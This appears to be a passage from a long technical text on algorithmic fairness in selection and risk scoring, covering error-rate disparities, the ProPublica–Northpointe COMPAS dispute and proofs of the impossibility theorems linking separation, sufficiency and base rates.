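A college that leaves the scores alone has separation for exact ability, but its false positive and false negative rates can still differ between groups. When Borsboom and coauthors asked colleagues about this, several expected the rates to be equal. Calculating error rates requires a yes-or-no outcome, so someone has to choose the level of ability that counts as suitable. That choice puts people who barely qualify in the same category as people who qualify easily.

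Borsboom and colleagues call a procedure selection invariant if it has the same sensitivity (1 − FNR), specificity (1 − FPR), PPV and negative predictive value (1 − FOR) in every group. In other words, the decision satisfies both separation and sufficiency, with suitability as the outcome.

Their simplest example has only two levels of ability, 1 and 2. Anyone above 0 is suitable, so every applicant is, and the college accepts everyone who scores above 0. With an error whose standard deviation is 1, an applicant of ability 1 has a 16% chance of failing and an applicant of ability 2 has a 2% chance, whatever their group. In group L, 80% of applicants have ability 1 and 20% have ability 2, and in group H these shares are reversed. The false negative rates are then

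group L: 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 13%

group H: 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 2% ≈ 5%.

Equally able applicants are equally likely to fail, yet a suitable applicant from group L is more than twice as likely to fail as one from group H. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining subgroups creates a relationship that exists in none of them.

The same thing happens when ability follows a bell curve. If the averages are still 0.5 and −0.5, the variances are still 1, and the level for suitability and the pass mark are both 0, the expected numbers for 1,000 applicants in each group are as follows.

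| | H: suitable | H: unsuitable | L: suitable | L: unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College accepts | 549 | 89 | 220 | 142 |
| College rejects | 142 | 220 | 89 | 549 |
| Total | 691 | 309 | 309 | 691 |

Sensitivity is 79% in group H (549/691) and 71% in group L (220/309). The false positive rate is 29% in group H and 21% in group L, so separation fails. Both differences favor group H, because its suitable applicants are less likely to be rejected and its unsuitable applicants are more likely to be accepted. Sufficiency fails too, since the positive predictive value is 86% in group H (549/638) and 61% in group L (220/362), and the false omission rate is 39% in group H and 14% in group L.

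The bank's 80% test satisfied separation because every would-be defaulter had the same chance of a wrong result, and so did every would-be repayer. On a noisy test with a pass mark, people closer to the mark are more likely to get a wrong result. An applicant with an ability of 0.25 fails 40% of the time, while one with an ability of 1.5 fails 7% of the time. In group L, 49% of suitable applicants are within half a point of the mark, compared with 28% in group H.

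Borsboom and colleagues proved that these differences always have the same direction if ability and error follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups. Take PPV, which is

P(suitable and accepted) / P(accepted),

and imagine raising the group's average ability m a little. For a bell curve with variance σ², this changes the number of people at each ability θ in proportion to (θ − m)/σ². The numerator therefore grows at a percentage rate given by the average of (θ − m)/σ² among suitable people whom the college accepts. The denominator grows at a rate given by the same average among everyone it accepts, suitable or not. Including the unsuitable people lowers the average, so the numerator grows faster and PPV rises with m.

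Sensitivity has P(suitable) as its denominator, so we compare the suitable people whom the college accepts with all suitable people. Those it accepts are abler on average, so sensitivity also rises with m. Borsboom and colleagues reach this result by exchanging the roles of ability and score. Specificity and negative predictive value fall as m rises, by the mirror image of these arguments.

To see how large the differences could be, they simulated two groups of equal size whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart, with a college that accepted either the top 5% or the top 25% of the combined groups. The difference in sensitivity was consistently 5 to 10 percentage points and changed little as they lowered the test's reliability toward 0.7. The difference in PPV grew quickly as reliability fell, reaching as much as 20 points.

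Tests like the SAT typically have a reliability above 0.8 in the general population, and often above 0.9, but their reliability is lower among one college's applicants. Students choose where to apply partly on the basis of their scores, so ability varies less among those applicants, while the error stays the same size. If the standard deviation of ability among applicants were half that in the general population, a reliability of 0.9 would drop to about 0.69.

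Correcting the scores for group membership would make the error rates more unequal. If the college accepts everyone whose expected ability, given score and group, is above 0, the pass mark on the original scale becomes −0.5 for group H and 0.5 for group L.

| Pass mark | Sensitivity (H / L) | FPR (H / L) | PPV (H / L) | Errors per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both groups | 79% / 71% | 29% / 21% | 86% / 61% | 231 |
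| −0.5 for H, 0.5 for L | 90% / 54% | 46% / 10% | 81% / 70% | 213 |

The college makes 18 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants, but it now rejects nearly half of the suitable applicants in group L and only a tenth of those in group H. The PPVs are closer but still unequal, even though the corrected score satisfies sufficiency.

A more accurate test would help more. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving anyone who scores near the pass mark extra questions of about that difficulty. They call this the dog bone method, because a plot of scores against abilities would be narrow in the middle and wide at the ends. It preserves measurement invariance and doesn't require the college to know anyone's group, but it reduces the differences in error rates without eliminating them. Giving a longer test to group L alone would narrow the gaps in sensitivity and PPV but widen those in specificity and negative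 predictive value.

### Beyond bell curves

Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected and extended the 2008 result. The original paper's inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value were the wrong way round for groups whose abilities have different spreads. The 2022 paper also identified the relevant quantity as (m_g − c)/σ_g, the number of standard deviations by which a group's average exceeds c, the level for suitability. The original paper had suggested that the ratio of a group's mean to its standard deviation had special importance, but that ratio worked only because the paper had set c at zero.

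Suppose (m_g − c)/σ_g is higher in group H. If ability also varies more in group H, sensitivity and PPV are higher there. If ability instead varies more in group L, specificity and negative predictive value are higher in group L. Either way, the decision violates both separation and sufficiency.

The extended result requires that the chance of acceptance rise with ability, in the same way for both groups. It does not require bell curves or even a numerical score, so it could apply to interviews or to the peer review of scientific papers. The distributions of ability must have the same shape in both groups, apart from their average and spread, and that shape must be log-concave. A log-concave distribution has a single peak or a flat top, and its tails shrink at least as fast as an exponential curve.

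When the spreads are equal, PPV is always higher in group H. Sensitivity is also higher in group H unless the upper tail is exactly exponential. An exponential tail has the same shape wherever it is cut, so the suitable people in both groups are equally far above the cut on average, and sensitivity is equal. With a heavier tail, which the theorem excludes, group L can have the higher sensitivity, because its few suitable members tend to be far above the cut. Nobody observes the distribution of ability directly, so the shape of its tail is usually an assumption.

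### When the noise differs by group

Economists were already studying scores that are noisier for one group than for another. In 1972 Edmund Phelps proposed that unprejudiced employers might still treat Black and white workers differently, because tests measure productivity imperfectly. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out his model, whose prediction formula is the same as Kelley's. An employer pays each worker their expected productivity, (1 − k)m_g + kS, where both k and m_g may depend on the group.

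If two groups are equally productive on average but the test is less reliable for one of them, pay rises less steeply with the score in that group. Its high scorers earn less than people with the same scores in the other group, and its low scorers earn more. Aigner and Cain pointed out that these differences cancel out, so both groups have the same average pay. They did not regard this as economic discrimination, which they defined as unequal pay for equal productivity rather than for equal test scores.

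Aigner and Cain described two ways noise alone could lower a group's average pay. First, cautious employers might pay less to workers whose productivity they are less sure of. But Aigner and Cain doubted that caution could explain wage gaps of perhaps 10% to 30%, since large firms can absorb the risk, and a large penalty would make it worthwhile to develop a better test. Second, employers might hire only people they expect to be above average. In the extreme case, the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other. The employer then hires the better half of the first group and nobody from the second, as with Cole's nearly flat prediction lines.

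Average productivity may also differ between groups, as Phelps assumed in part of his paper. A worker from the group with the lower average then earns less than an equally productive worker from the other group, so the dilemma of the corrected score also arises with wages. Aigner and Cain did not call this economic discrimination in the labor market either, because each group's average pay still matches its average productivity. They would generally attribute the difference in productivity to earlier discrimination, for example in schooling.

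An employer who ignores differences in reliability can also select equally qualified groups at different rates. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, studied employers who pick the highest scores without realizing that they judge one group less precisely. In their model, both groups have the same distribution of true quality. Because noise spreads scores out, the noisier group has more very high scores and more very low ones. It is therefore overrepresented when the employer takes fewer than half of the candidates and underrepresented when the employer takes more than half.

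Suppose two groups are the same size, and ability has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in each. The test's error has a variance of 0.25 in one group and 1 in the other. A college has places for about 12% of applicants.

| Rule | Share admitted, precisely measured group | Share admitted, noisily measured group | Average ability of entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 9.0% | 14.4% | 1.31 |
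| Equal admission rates | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Highest expected ability | 14.4% | 9.0% | 1.36 |

Emelianov and colleagues proved that, in their model, selecting from each group at the same rate always produces better entrants on average than taking the highest scores. A quota therefore improves quality here, though people often assume quotas reduce it. The proof depends on the groups being equally good and on the college not adjusting for noise. A college that knows how reliable the scores are can do slightly better by admitting more of the precisely measured group, as in Aigner and Cain's extreme case. If the scores only determine a shortlist and interviews then reveal true quality, equal rates can also slightly reduce quality, depending on the shortlist's length.

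Unequal noise also violates measurement invariance, even when the errors average zero in both groups. If the college takes the highest scores, the pass mark in this example is 1.5. An applicant with an ability of 2 has an 84% chance of admission in the precisely measured group and 69% in the noisily measured one. For an applicant with an ability of 1, the chances are 16% and 31%. Noise lowers the chances of the strongest applicants and raises the chances of those just below the mark.

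How well a college's entrants later perform does not show which group the college judges less accurately. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, proved that if a college admits a fixed share of a group, more noise never raises the average ability of those it admits. With a fixed pass mark, more noise can raise that average, but if ability and error follow independent bell curves, this happens only when a noiseless test would admit more than about 80% of the group. More noise then makes the college reject many people whose true ability is just above the mark, and without them the average ability of its entrants can be higher, although the total loss from its mistakes increases. So if one group's entrants do better than another's, that group may be more able, may face a higher pass mark, or may have noisier scores.

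## 2016: the dispute over the COMPAS risk score

In 2016, forty years after psychologists stopped looking for a formula for fair selection, a dispute over the same two criteria began about COMPAS, a program that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica article, reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS (now called Equivant), replied that the scores predicted equally well for both groups. Both sides used the same records from Broward County, Florida.

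### A score from 1 to 10

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe calculates the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported that the company does not disclose the formula. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are deciles that rank defendants against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Like the bank's marks from 0 to 100, they could satisfy sufficiency without being probabilities.

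Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment, but courts came to use it for other decisions. Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and Wisconsin judges saw the scores at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report gave him high scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them among his reasons for ruling out probation, though he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

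The court upheld the sentence in July 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores if other factors independently support the decision, and it required the scores to come with written warnings about the tool's limitations. The court cited ProPublica's investigation (ProPublica, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, 2016).

### What ProPublica counted

*Machine Bias* opens with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record scored 8, and a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, while he was in prison for another theft. By ProPublica's estimate, the ten-point score ranked a random pair of defendants correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score this noisy will produce some pairs like this in any group, so the evidence of bias has to come from counts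 across many defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where the counts came from. The county sheriff supplied scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and the journalists kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 1, 2016. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

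The journalists set Y = 1 if a person was arrested again within two years, the period used in Northpointe's own guide. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. They set R = 1 for any score of 5 or above because, according to the guide, supervision agencies pay more attention to medium and high scores than to low ones. The journalists chose this threshold for their analysis, and the judges in the data did not necessarily use it to make decisions.

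These are the counts for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in the two-year sample.

| | Black: new arrest | Black: no new arrest | White: new arrest | White: no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low score | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

ProPublica's headline figures compare defendants who had the same outcome. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had a medium or high score, was 45% for Black defendants (805/1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349/1,488). The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score, was 28% for Black defendants (532/1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461/966). The separate score for violent crime showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

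The journalists also fitted a regression to predict who would get a medium or high score. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get one than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and the same outcome over the next two years.

### Northpointe's reading of the same table

In July 2016 Northpointe (now Equivant) published a technical report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. The company's summary, *Response to ProPublica*, objects that ProPublica chose statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates. In the table, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again.

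Northpointe preferred to calculate along the rows. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants (1,369/2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505/854) had a new arrest. Among those with a low score, the rates were 35% (532/1,522) and 29% (461/1,600). These are the PPV and FOR, and both differ much less between the groups than the error rates do. A judge who saw the label "medium or high" could draw much the same conclusion from it whatever the defendant's race.

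ProPublica was asking for separation and Northpointe for sufficiency, and neither had made an arithmetical mistake. ProPublica had itself published the 63% and 59% figures, and wrote that COMPAS was right about equally often for both races but "made mistakes in very different ways". Sufficiency held only approximately, since the gap of 6 percentage points in FOR is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. At each label, a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants were arrested again, so by the sufficiency criterion the labels were slightly lenient toward Black defendants. This is unexpected for a score accused of bias against them.

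### The criminologists' reply

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, two criminal justice researchers and an official of the federal courts' administrative office, independently reached Northpointe's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalyzed ProPublica's records for 5,278 Black and white defendants, using the standards that psychologists apply to educational tests. They said they were not advocating COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing, but they worried that a faulty study could discredit tools that might help to reduce imprisonment.

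Their main test was essentially Cleary's 1966 test of whether one prediction line fits both groups. With age and sex held constant, each extra point on the COMPAS scale was associated with 30% higher odds of a new arrest. With the score also held constant, the odds were 9% higher for Black defendants, which was not a statistically significant difference, and the slope of the line did not differ by race. The score ranked defendants about equally well in each group, with an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Within each of the three bands, the two groups also had similar rearrest rates.

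| Band | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 35% | 29% |
| Medium (5–7) | 56% | 53% |
| High (8–10) | 75% | 73% |

The larger gap in the low band may be partly due to the mix of scores within it, as with the bank's refused applicants who scored 0.6 or 0.9. ProPublica found that white defendants' scores clustered at the bottom of the scale while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly, so a white defendant in the low band was more likely to have a 1 than a 4.

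Flores and colleagues made several other complaints. They were right that a higher average score for one group does not prove bias, and that ProPublica gave too much weight to an interaction between race and score with a p-value of 0.0578. They also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. This objection is weaker, because Broward County was using the scales on defendants awaiting trial. The criticism therefore applies to the county as much as to the journalists, and Flores and colleagues used the same defendants in their own reanalysis.

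Critics thought ProPublica's regression had its variables reversed, because it used later arrests to explain a score assigned earlier. That would be a mistake in a model meant to predict arrests, but a test of separation has to hold the outcome fixed and compare scores across groups, as Darlington's second condition did in 1971.

Finally, they objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, and recommended also trying a cutoff of 8. ProPublica had already tried this and found false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Flores and colleagues' tables give similar figures, with Black defendants first in each cell.

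| Flagged if the score is | FPR | FNR | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or above | 42% / 22% | 28% / 50% | 65% / 59% | 35% / 29% |
| 8 or above | 14% / 5% | 62% / 80% | 75% / 73% | 44% / 35% |

With the higher cut, false positives become much rarer for everyone. But among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants are about three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged, up from about twice as likely. The PPVs move closer together. The higher cut therefore does not answer ProPublica's criticism, but it makes one half of Northpointe's defense look stronger.

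### Do base rates explain the error rates?

Northpointe's point about base rates applies when a score has to mean the same thing in both groups. The group with a higher rate of new arrests will then usually have more people with high scores, and some of them will have no new arrest. But a higher base rate does not automatically raise the false positive rate, as the bank's 80% test showed.

The figures from Flores and colleagues allow a rough check on how much of the gap this explains. The check assumes that Black and white defendants in the same band had the same rearrest rate, equal to the band's overall rate (32%, 55% and 75%), and keeps the actual number of defendants of each race in each band. With a cut at 5, the false positive rates would then be 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants, which match the actual rates to the nearest point. The false negative rates would be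 27% and 51%, compared with actual rates of 28% and 50%.

The gap arises almost entirely because Black defendants more often had medium and high scores, not because a band means something different for each race. Northpointe was right about this, but this does not remove the disparity ProPublica found. Among defendants who would have had no new arrest, Black defendants were still about twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score.

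Within months, researchers proved that no adjustment to COMPAS could have fully satisfied both sides. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk and colleagues (2017) name different base rates as a major complication in practice. Others estimated how much equal error rates would reduce public safety in Broward County.

### An error in the sample

The economist Barenstein plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening and found a mistake in the data used in the dispute (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for a full two years only if they were screened by April 1, 2014. The journalists correctly dropped people screened later who had no new arrest, but mistakenly kept those who had one.

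This added 998 people to the sample, all with a new arrest. Without them, the number of defendants falls from 7,214 to 6,216, and the share with a new arrest falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the error when they reanalyzed ProPublica's files. The next table shows the rates recalculated from Barenstein's corrected counts, again with Black defendants first.

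| Quantity | ProPublica's sample | Corrected sample |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% / 39% | 43% / 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% / 23% | 45% / 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% / 48% | 28% / 49% |
| PPV | 63% / 59% | 55% / 49% |
| FOR | 35% / 29% | 27% / 22% |

Correcting ProPublica's data mistake cannot change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake affected none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra people had nearly the same mix of scores as the other people with new arrests. ProPublica's headline finding therefore stays almost the same.

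The correction weakens the figures on Northpointe's side more. Both PPVs fall by 8 points or more, and the gap between them grows from about 4 points to 6. Slightly more than half of the white defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest. The gap in FOR hardly changes. Sufficiency is still much closer to holding than separation is, but a "medium or high" score predicted a new arrest less reliably than either side had believed.

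Barenstein left other oddities uncorrected so that his results would be comparable. For example, ProPublica had dropped the last 756 people on its list for no apparent reason, and nobody knows how many defendants moved out of Florida or died during the two years. He also tested an earlier cut-off, in January 2014, to allow for time people spent in prison. The overall rearrest rate was practically the same, at 36.3%.

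### What the records can show

Other researchers doubt that even a corrected file can settle whether COMPAS was fair. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao and colleagues (2021) argue that data on pretrial risk scores can contain many measurement biases and errors, which limit what the data can show about real outcomes. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their concerns about COMPAS, including the recorded outcome (an arrest is an imperfect stand-in for an offense), the recording of race, and racial bias in the other variables. ProPublica's data uses the race recorded by the sheriff's office.

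*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris et al., 2022) points out that the data also lack a clear record of whom the county released before trial and whom it detained. ProPublica subtracted time in jail from the follow-up period, but this may not fully account for detention. Barenstein cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill, who found that COMPAS scores influenced bail decisions in Broward County and that longer detention affected whether people reoffended. If so, the scores influenced the outcomes that both sides used to evaluate them.

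Unlike Barenstein's correction, these criticisms do not provide new rates. The 45% and 23% accurately describe the county's arrest records, but no one knows how much they would change if the records showed either actual offenses or what defendants would have done on release. Bao and colleagues consider such datasets poorly suited to benchmarking new fairness methods, but researchers have continued to use this one. For example, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses it as a case study.

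## 2016 to 2017: the impossibility theorems and their proofs

ProPublica published *Machine Bias* in May 2016. Within a year, three teams working separately had proved that equal error rates and equally meaningful scores are incompatible when base rates differ, apart from a few special cases. The proofs use little more than fractions, and a reader can check each one on the bank's two groups of 1,000 applicants, with default rates of 50% in group H and 20% in group L. The theorems make different assumptions and so have different exceptions, which summaries often get wrong. All of them assume that every group contains some people with each outcome, since otherwise one of the group's error rates would have a denominator of zero.

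### An identity for yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, pointed out that the base rate, the PPV and the two error rates are tied together by one equation. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. It contains pN would-be defaulters, and the bank flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so

TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

It also contains (1 − p)N would-be repayers, and the bank flags a share FPR of them, so

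FP = (1 − p)N × FPR.

Among the flagged applicants, true and false positives are in the proportion PPV to 1 − PPV, which means that FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the first two lines into the third and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This is pure accounting. It holds for any table with at least one true positive, however the bank makes its decisions.

Suppose the bank achieves a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. The second factor is then 0.25 and the third is 0.8. The first factor, the odds of default, is 1 in group H but 0.25 in group L. The false positive rate is therefore 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group H and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group L. Counting applicants gives the same rates. In group L, the bank refuses 160 of the 200 would-be defaulters, and for these to be 80% of all refusals, it must also refuse 40 of the 800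 repayers, or 5%. In group H, it refuses 400 of the 500 would-be defaulters and 100 of the 500 repayers, or 20%.

Chouldechova used the identity to explain the COMPAS figures. In ProPublica's table, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. If both groups had had the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, which equals 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38 under the identity. The factor of 0.85 comes from the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants, which narrowed the gap, and the factor of 1.38 comes from their lower false negative rate, which widened it.

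To find the exceptions, it helps to multiply out the fractions, as Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, do:

[p/(1 − p)] × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) = FPR × PPV.

If all three rates are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the left-hand side can match for two different base rates only if (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) is zero. This happens if the test flags no would-be defaulters, which is of little practical interest, or if PPV is 100%, meaning there are no false positives. The second case does not require perfect prediction. A test that catches 60% of would-be defaulters in each group and never flags a repayer has the same PPV (100%), FPR (0%) and FNR (40%) in both. Chouldechova's statement that the rates cannot all match when base rates differ therefore needs an exception for these two cases. The 60% test still does not satisfy sufficiency, because its false omission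 rate is 29% in group H (200/700) and 9% in group L (80/880).

### Bayes' rule: equal evidence, unequal odds

The same conflict follows from Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the evidence appears among would-be defaulters divided by its rate among repayers. For a flag from the bank's 80% test, it is 80%/20% = 4. A flag therefore raises the odds of default from 1:1 to 4:1 in group H, a probability of 80%, and from 1:4 to 1:1 in group L, a probability of 50%. When the test clears an applicant, the likelihood ratio is 20%/80% = 1/4, which lowers the odds to 1:4 in group H (20%) and 1:16 in group L (about 6%). These probabilities match the PPVs and false omission rates calculated from the original counts.

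Under separation, every score has the same likelihood ratio in both groups. The odds of default before scoring are four times as high in group H as in group L, so they are also four times as high at any given score. Sufficiency requires the odds at each score to be equal in both groups. Only odds of zero or infinity stay the same when multiplied by four, so both criteria can hold only if, at each score, either everyone defaults or everyone repays.

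The rule also gives the likelihood ratios the bank would need for a flag to mean the same thing in both groups. Raising the odds of default from 1:4 to 4:1 in group L takes a likelihood ratio of 16, compared with 4 in group H. The 80% and 5% in the identity's example give that ratio of 16. The bank therefore needs stronger evidence to reach the same conclusion about someone from the group that defaults less often.

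### Average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a theorem about scores rather than decisions. A score can meet their three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for would-be defaulters in both groups ("balance for the positive class"), and the same average score for would-be repayers in both groups ("balance for the negative class"). The two balance conditions are weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match within each outcome, so the theorem is stronger than one that assumes separation.

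The shortest proof is in an appendix by Smola and Smola. Let s₁ be the average score of would-be defaulters and s₀ the average score of would-be repayers. The balance conditions require each average to be the same in group H as in group L.

1. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. If 100 people score 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them would default. Adding over all the scores, the group's total score equals its number of would-be defaulters.
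2. The average score is also a weighted average over the two outcomes, so p_H = p_H s₁ + (1 − p_H) s₀ and p_L = p_L s₁ + (1 − p_L) s₀.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives p_H − p_L = (p_H − p_L)(s₁ − s₀).
4. If the base rates differ, dividing by p_H − p_L leaves s₁ − s₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. Every would-be defaulter must then score exactly 1, and every would-be repayer exactly 0.

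Step 3 has the same form as Darlington's 1971 equation for correlations, with one factor for the difference between groups and one for imperfect prediction.

Rearranging step 2 shows where the trouble comes from:

p(1 − s₁) = (1 − p)s₀.

The left side is the total amount by which defaulters' scores fall short of 1, and the right side is the total amount by which repayers' scores exceed 0. Calibration makes the two totals equal. Group H has one repayer for every defaulter, so the average excess equals the average shortfall. Group L has four repayers for every defaulter, so the average excess is a quarter of the average shortfall. For the calibrated score that the bank derived from its 80% test, the average shortfall and excess are both 0.32 in group H, while in group L they are 0.59 and 0.15. The two groups can have the same average shortfall and the same average excess only if both averages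 are zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the result geometrically. Each equation in step 2 describes a line in the plane with coordinates s₀ and s₁, and both lines pass through the point where s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1. When the base rates are unequal, the lines have different slopes, so they meet only at that point.

Their theorem holds even if the bank knows the true chance of default for every possible file, can assign scores partly at random, and can use files that reveal the applicant's group. So more data about the same files or a better algorithm would not let the bank meet all the conditions. The theorem also applies to a loan officer who writes down probabilities by hand. The file could itself be the output of a calibrated tool, such as a credit score, so adjusting that output later cannot meet all the conditions either.

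The theorem assumes calibration, but Smola and Smola extend it to sufficiency. Replacing each score value with the default rate of the people who received it makes the score calibrated, and if the old score satisfied separation, so does the new one. By the proof above, the new score is perfect. The old score therefore also identified every defaulter without error, though its scale may have been odd, such as 0 for all the defaulters and 100 for all the repayers.

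### Weakening calibration

Calibration imposes a condition at every score, which raises the question of whether a weaker criterion could be compatible with equal error rates. The philosopher Benjamin Eva had proposed one weaker criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. The idea is that average scores should differ between groups only as much as base rates do. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with two groups of three people, with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3. If everyone in the first group scores 5/6 and everyone in the second scores 1/2, both averages are 1/6 above their group's base rate, so the scores satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated.

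Even this is too much to ask. The amount by which a group's average score exceeds its base rate is

(1 − p)s₀ − p(1 − s₁) = s₀ − p(s₀ + 1 − s₁).

If both groups have the same s₀ and s₁, they can have the same excess only if they also have the same p, or if s₀ + 1 − s₁ = 0, which again means a perfect score. Calibration is the special case in which the excess is zero.

Stewart and colleagues add that the result survives if base rate tracking compares ratios instead of differences, and they omit the proof because it is similar. They overlooked an exception. Suppose 60% of the would-be defaulters in each group get a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. The average score is 0.30 in group H and 0.12 in group L, which is 60% of the base rate in both cases. In both groups, would-be defaulters average 0.6 and would-be repayers average 0. All the conditions hold, yet the base rates differ and the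 score misses 40% of defaulters. The ratio of average score to base rate is s₀(1 − p)/p + s₁, where p is the base rate and s₀ and s₁ are the average scores of repayers and defaulters, so the claim is correct as long as some repayer has a score above 0.

For a yes-or-no decision, this ratio is the number of people flagged divided by the number with a positive outcome, which is Thorndike's measure from 1971. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, proved that equalizing it conflicts with separation and with sufficiency, as well as those two with each other, provided that base rates differ and false positives and false negatives both occur. Under separation, the ratio is (1 − FNR) + FPR × (1 − p)/p, which changes with p unless there are no false positives. Under sufficiency, let q be the share of a group that the bank flags. Then

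p/q = PPV + FOR × (1 − q)/q.

Groups with the same PPV and FOR but different base rates must have different values of q, so the ratio differs between the groups unless FOR is zero.

COMPAS shows this third disparity too. Miconi calculated that 59% of Black defendants had a medium or high score and 51% were rearrested, while 35% of white defendants had such a score and 39% were rearrested. Black defendants were thus flagged more often than they were rearrested, and white defendants less often. A score with roughly equal PPVs and FORs across the two groups was bound to produce a gap in this direction.

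### More than two outcomes

Outcomes and decisions can each take more than two values. For example, a borrower may repay on time, repay late or default, and a bank may offer several kinds of loan. Benger and Ligett state the general theorem that separation and sufficiency cannot both hold if group and outcome are not independent and every combination of group, outcome and decision has a positive probability. Statisticians call the second assumption full support.

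The proof takes a few lines. Under separation, once the outcome is known, the decision says nothing more about a person's group, so P(A = a | R = r, Y = y) = P(A = a | Y = y). Under sufficiency, once the decision is known, the outcome says nothing more about the group, so the same probability equals P(A = a | R = r). Hence

P(A = a | Y = y) = P(A = a | R = r)

for every pair of outcome and decision that can occur together. With full support, all pairs can. Hold r fixed and go through the outcomes one by one, and the share of people from group a must be the same for each. Group and outcome are then independent after all.

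Full support is a stronger assumption than necessary. It excludes perfect prediction, since a perfect decision never pairs R = 1 with Y = 0. Smola and Smola point out that, for two outcomes, perfect prediction is the only exception when this assumption is dropped. For more outcomes, by the equation above, a score that satisfies separation also satisfies sufficiency if and only if outcomes with different mixes of groups never share a score.

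Benger and Ligett's appendix contains a case that meets this condition without perfect prediction. In loan terms, each borrower has three payments to make, and the outcome is which of them the borrower misses, so there are eight possible outcomes. Borrowers miss each payment independently, with probability 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The score is the number of missed payments.

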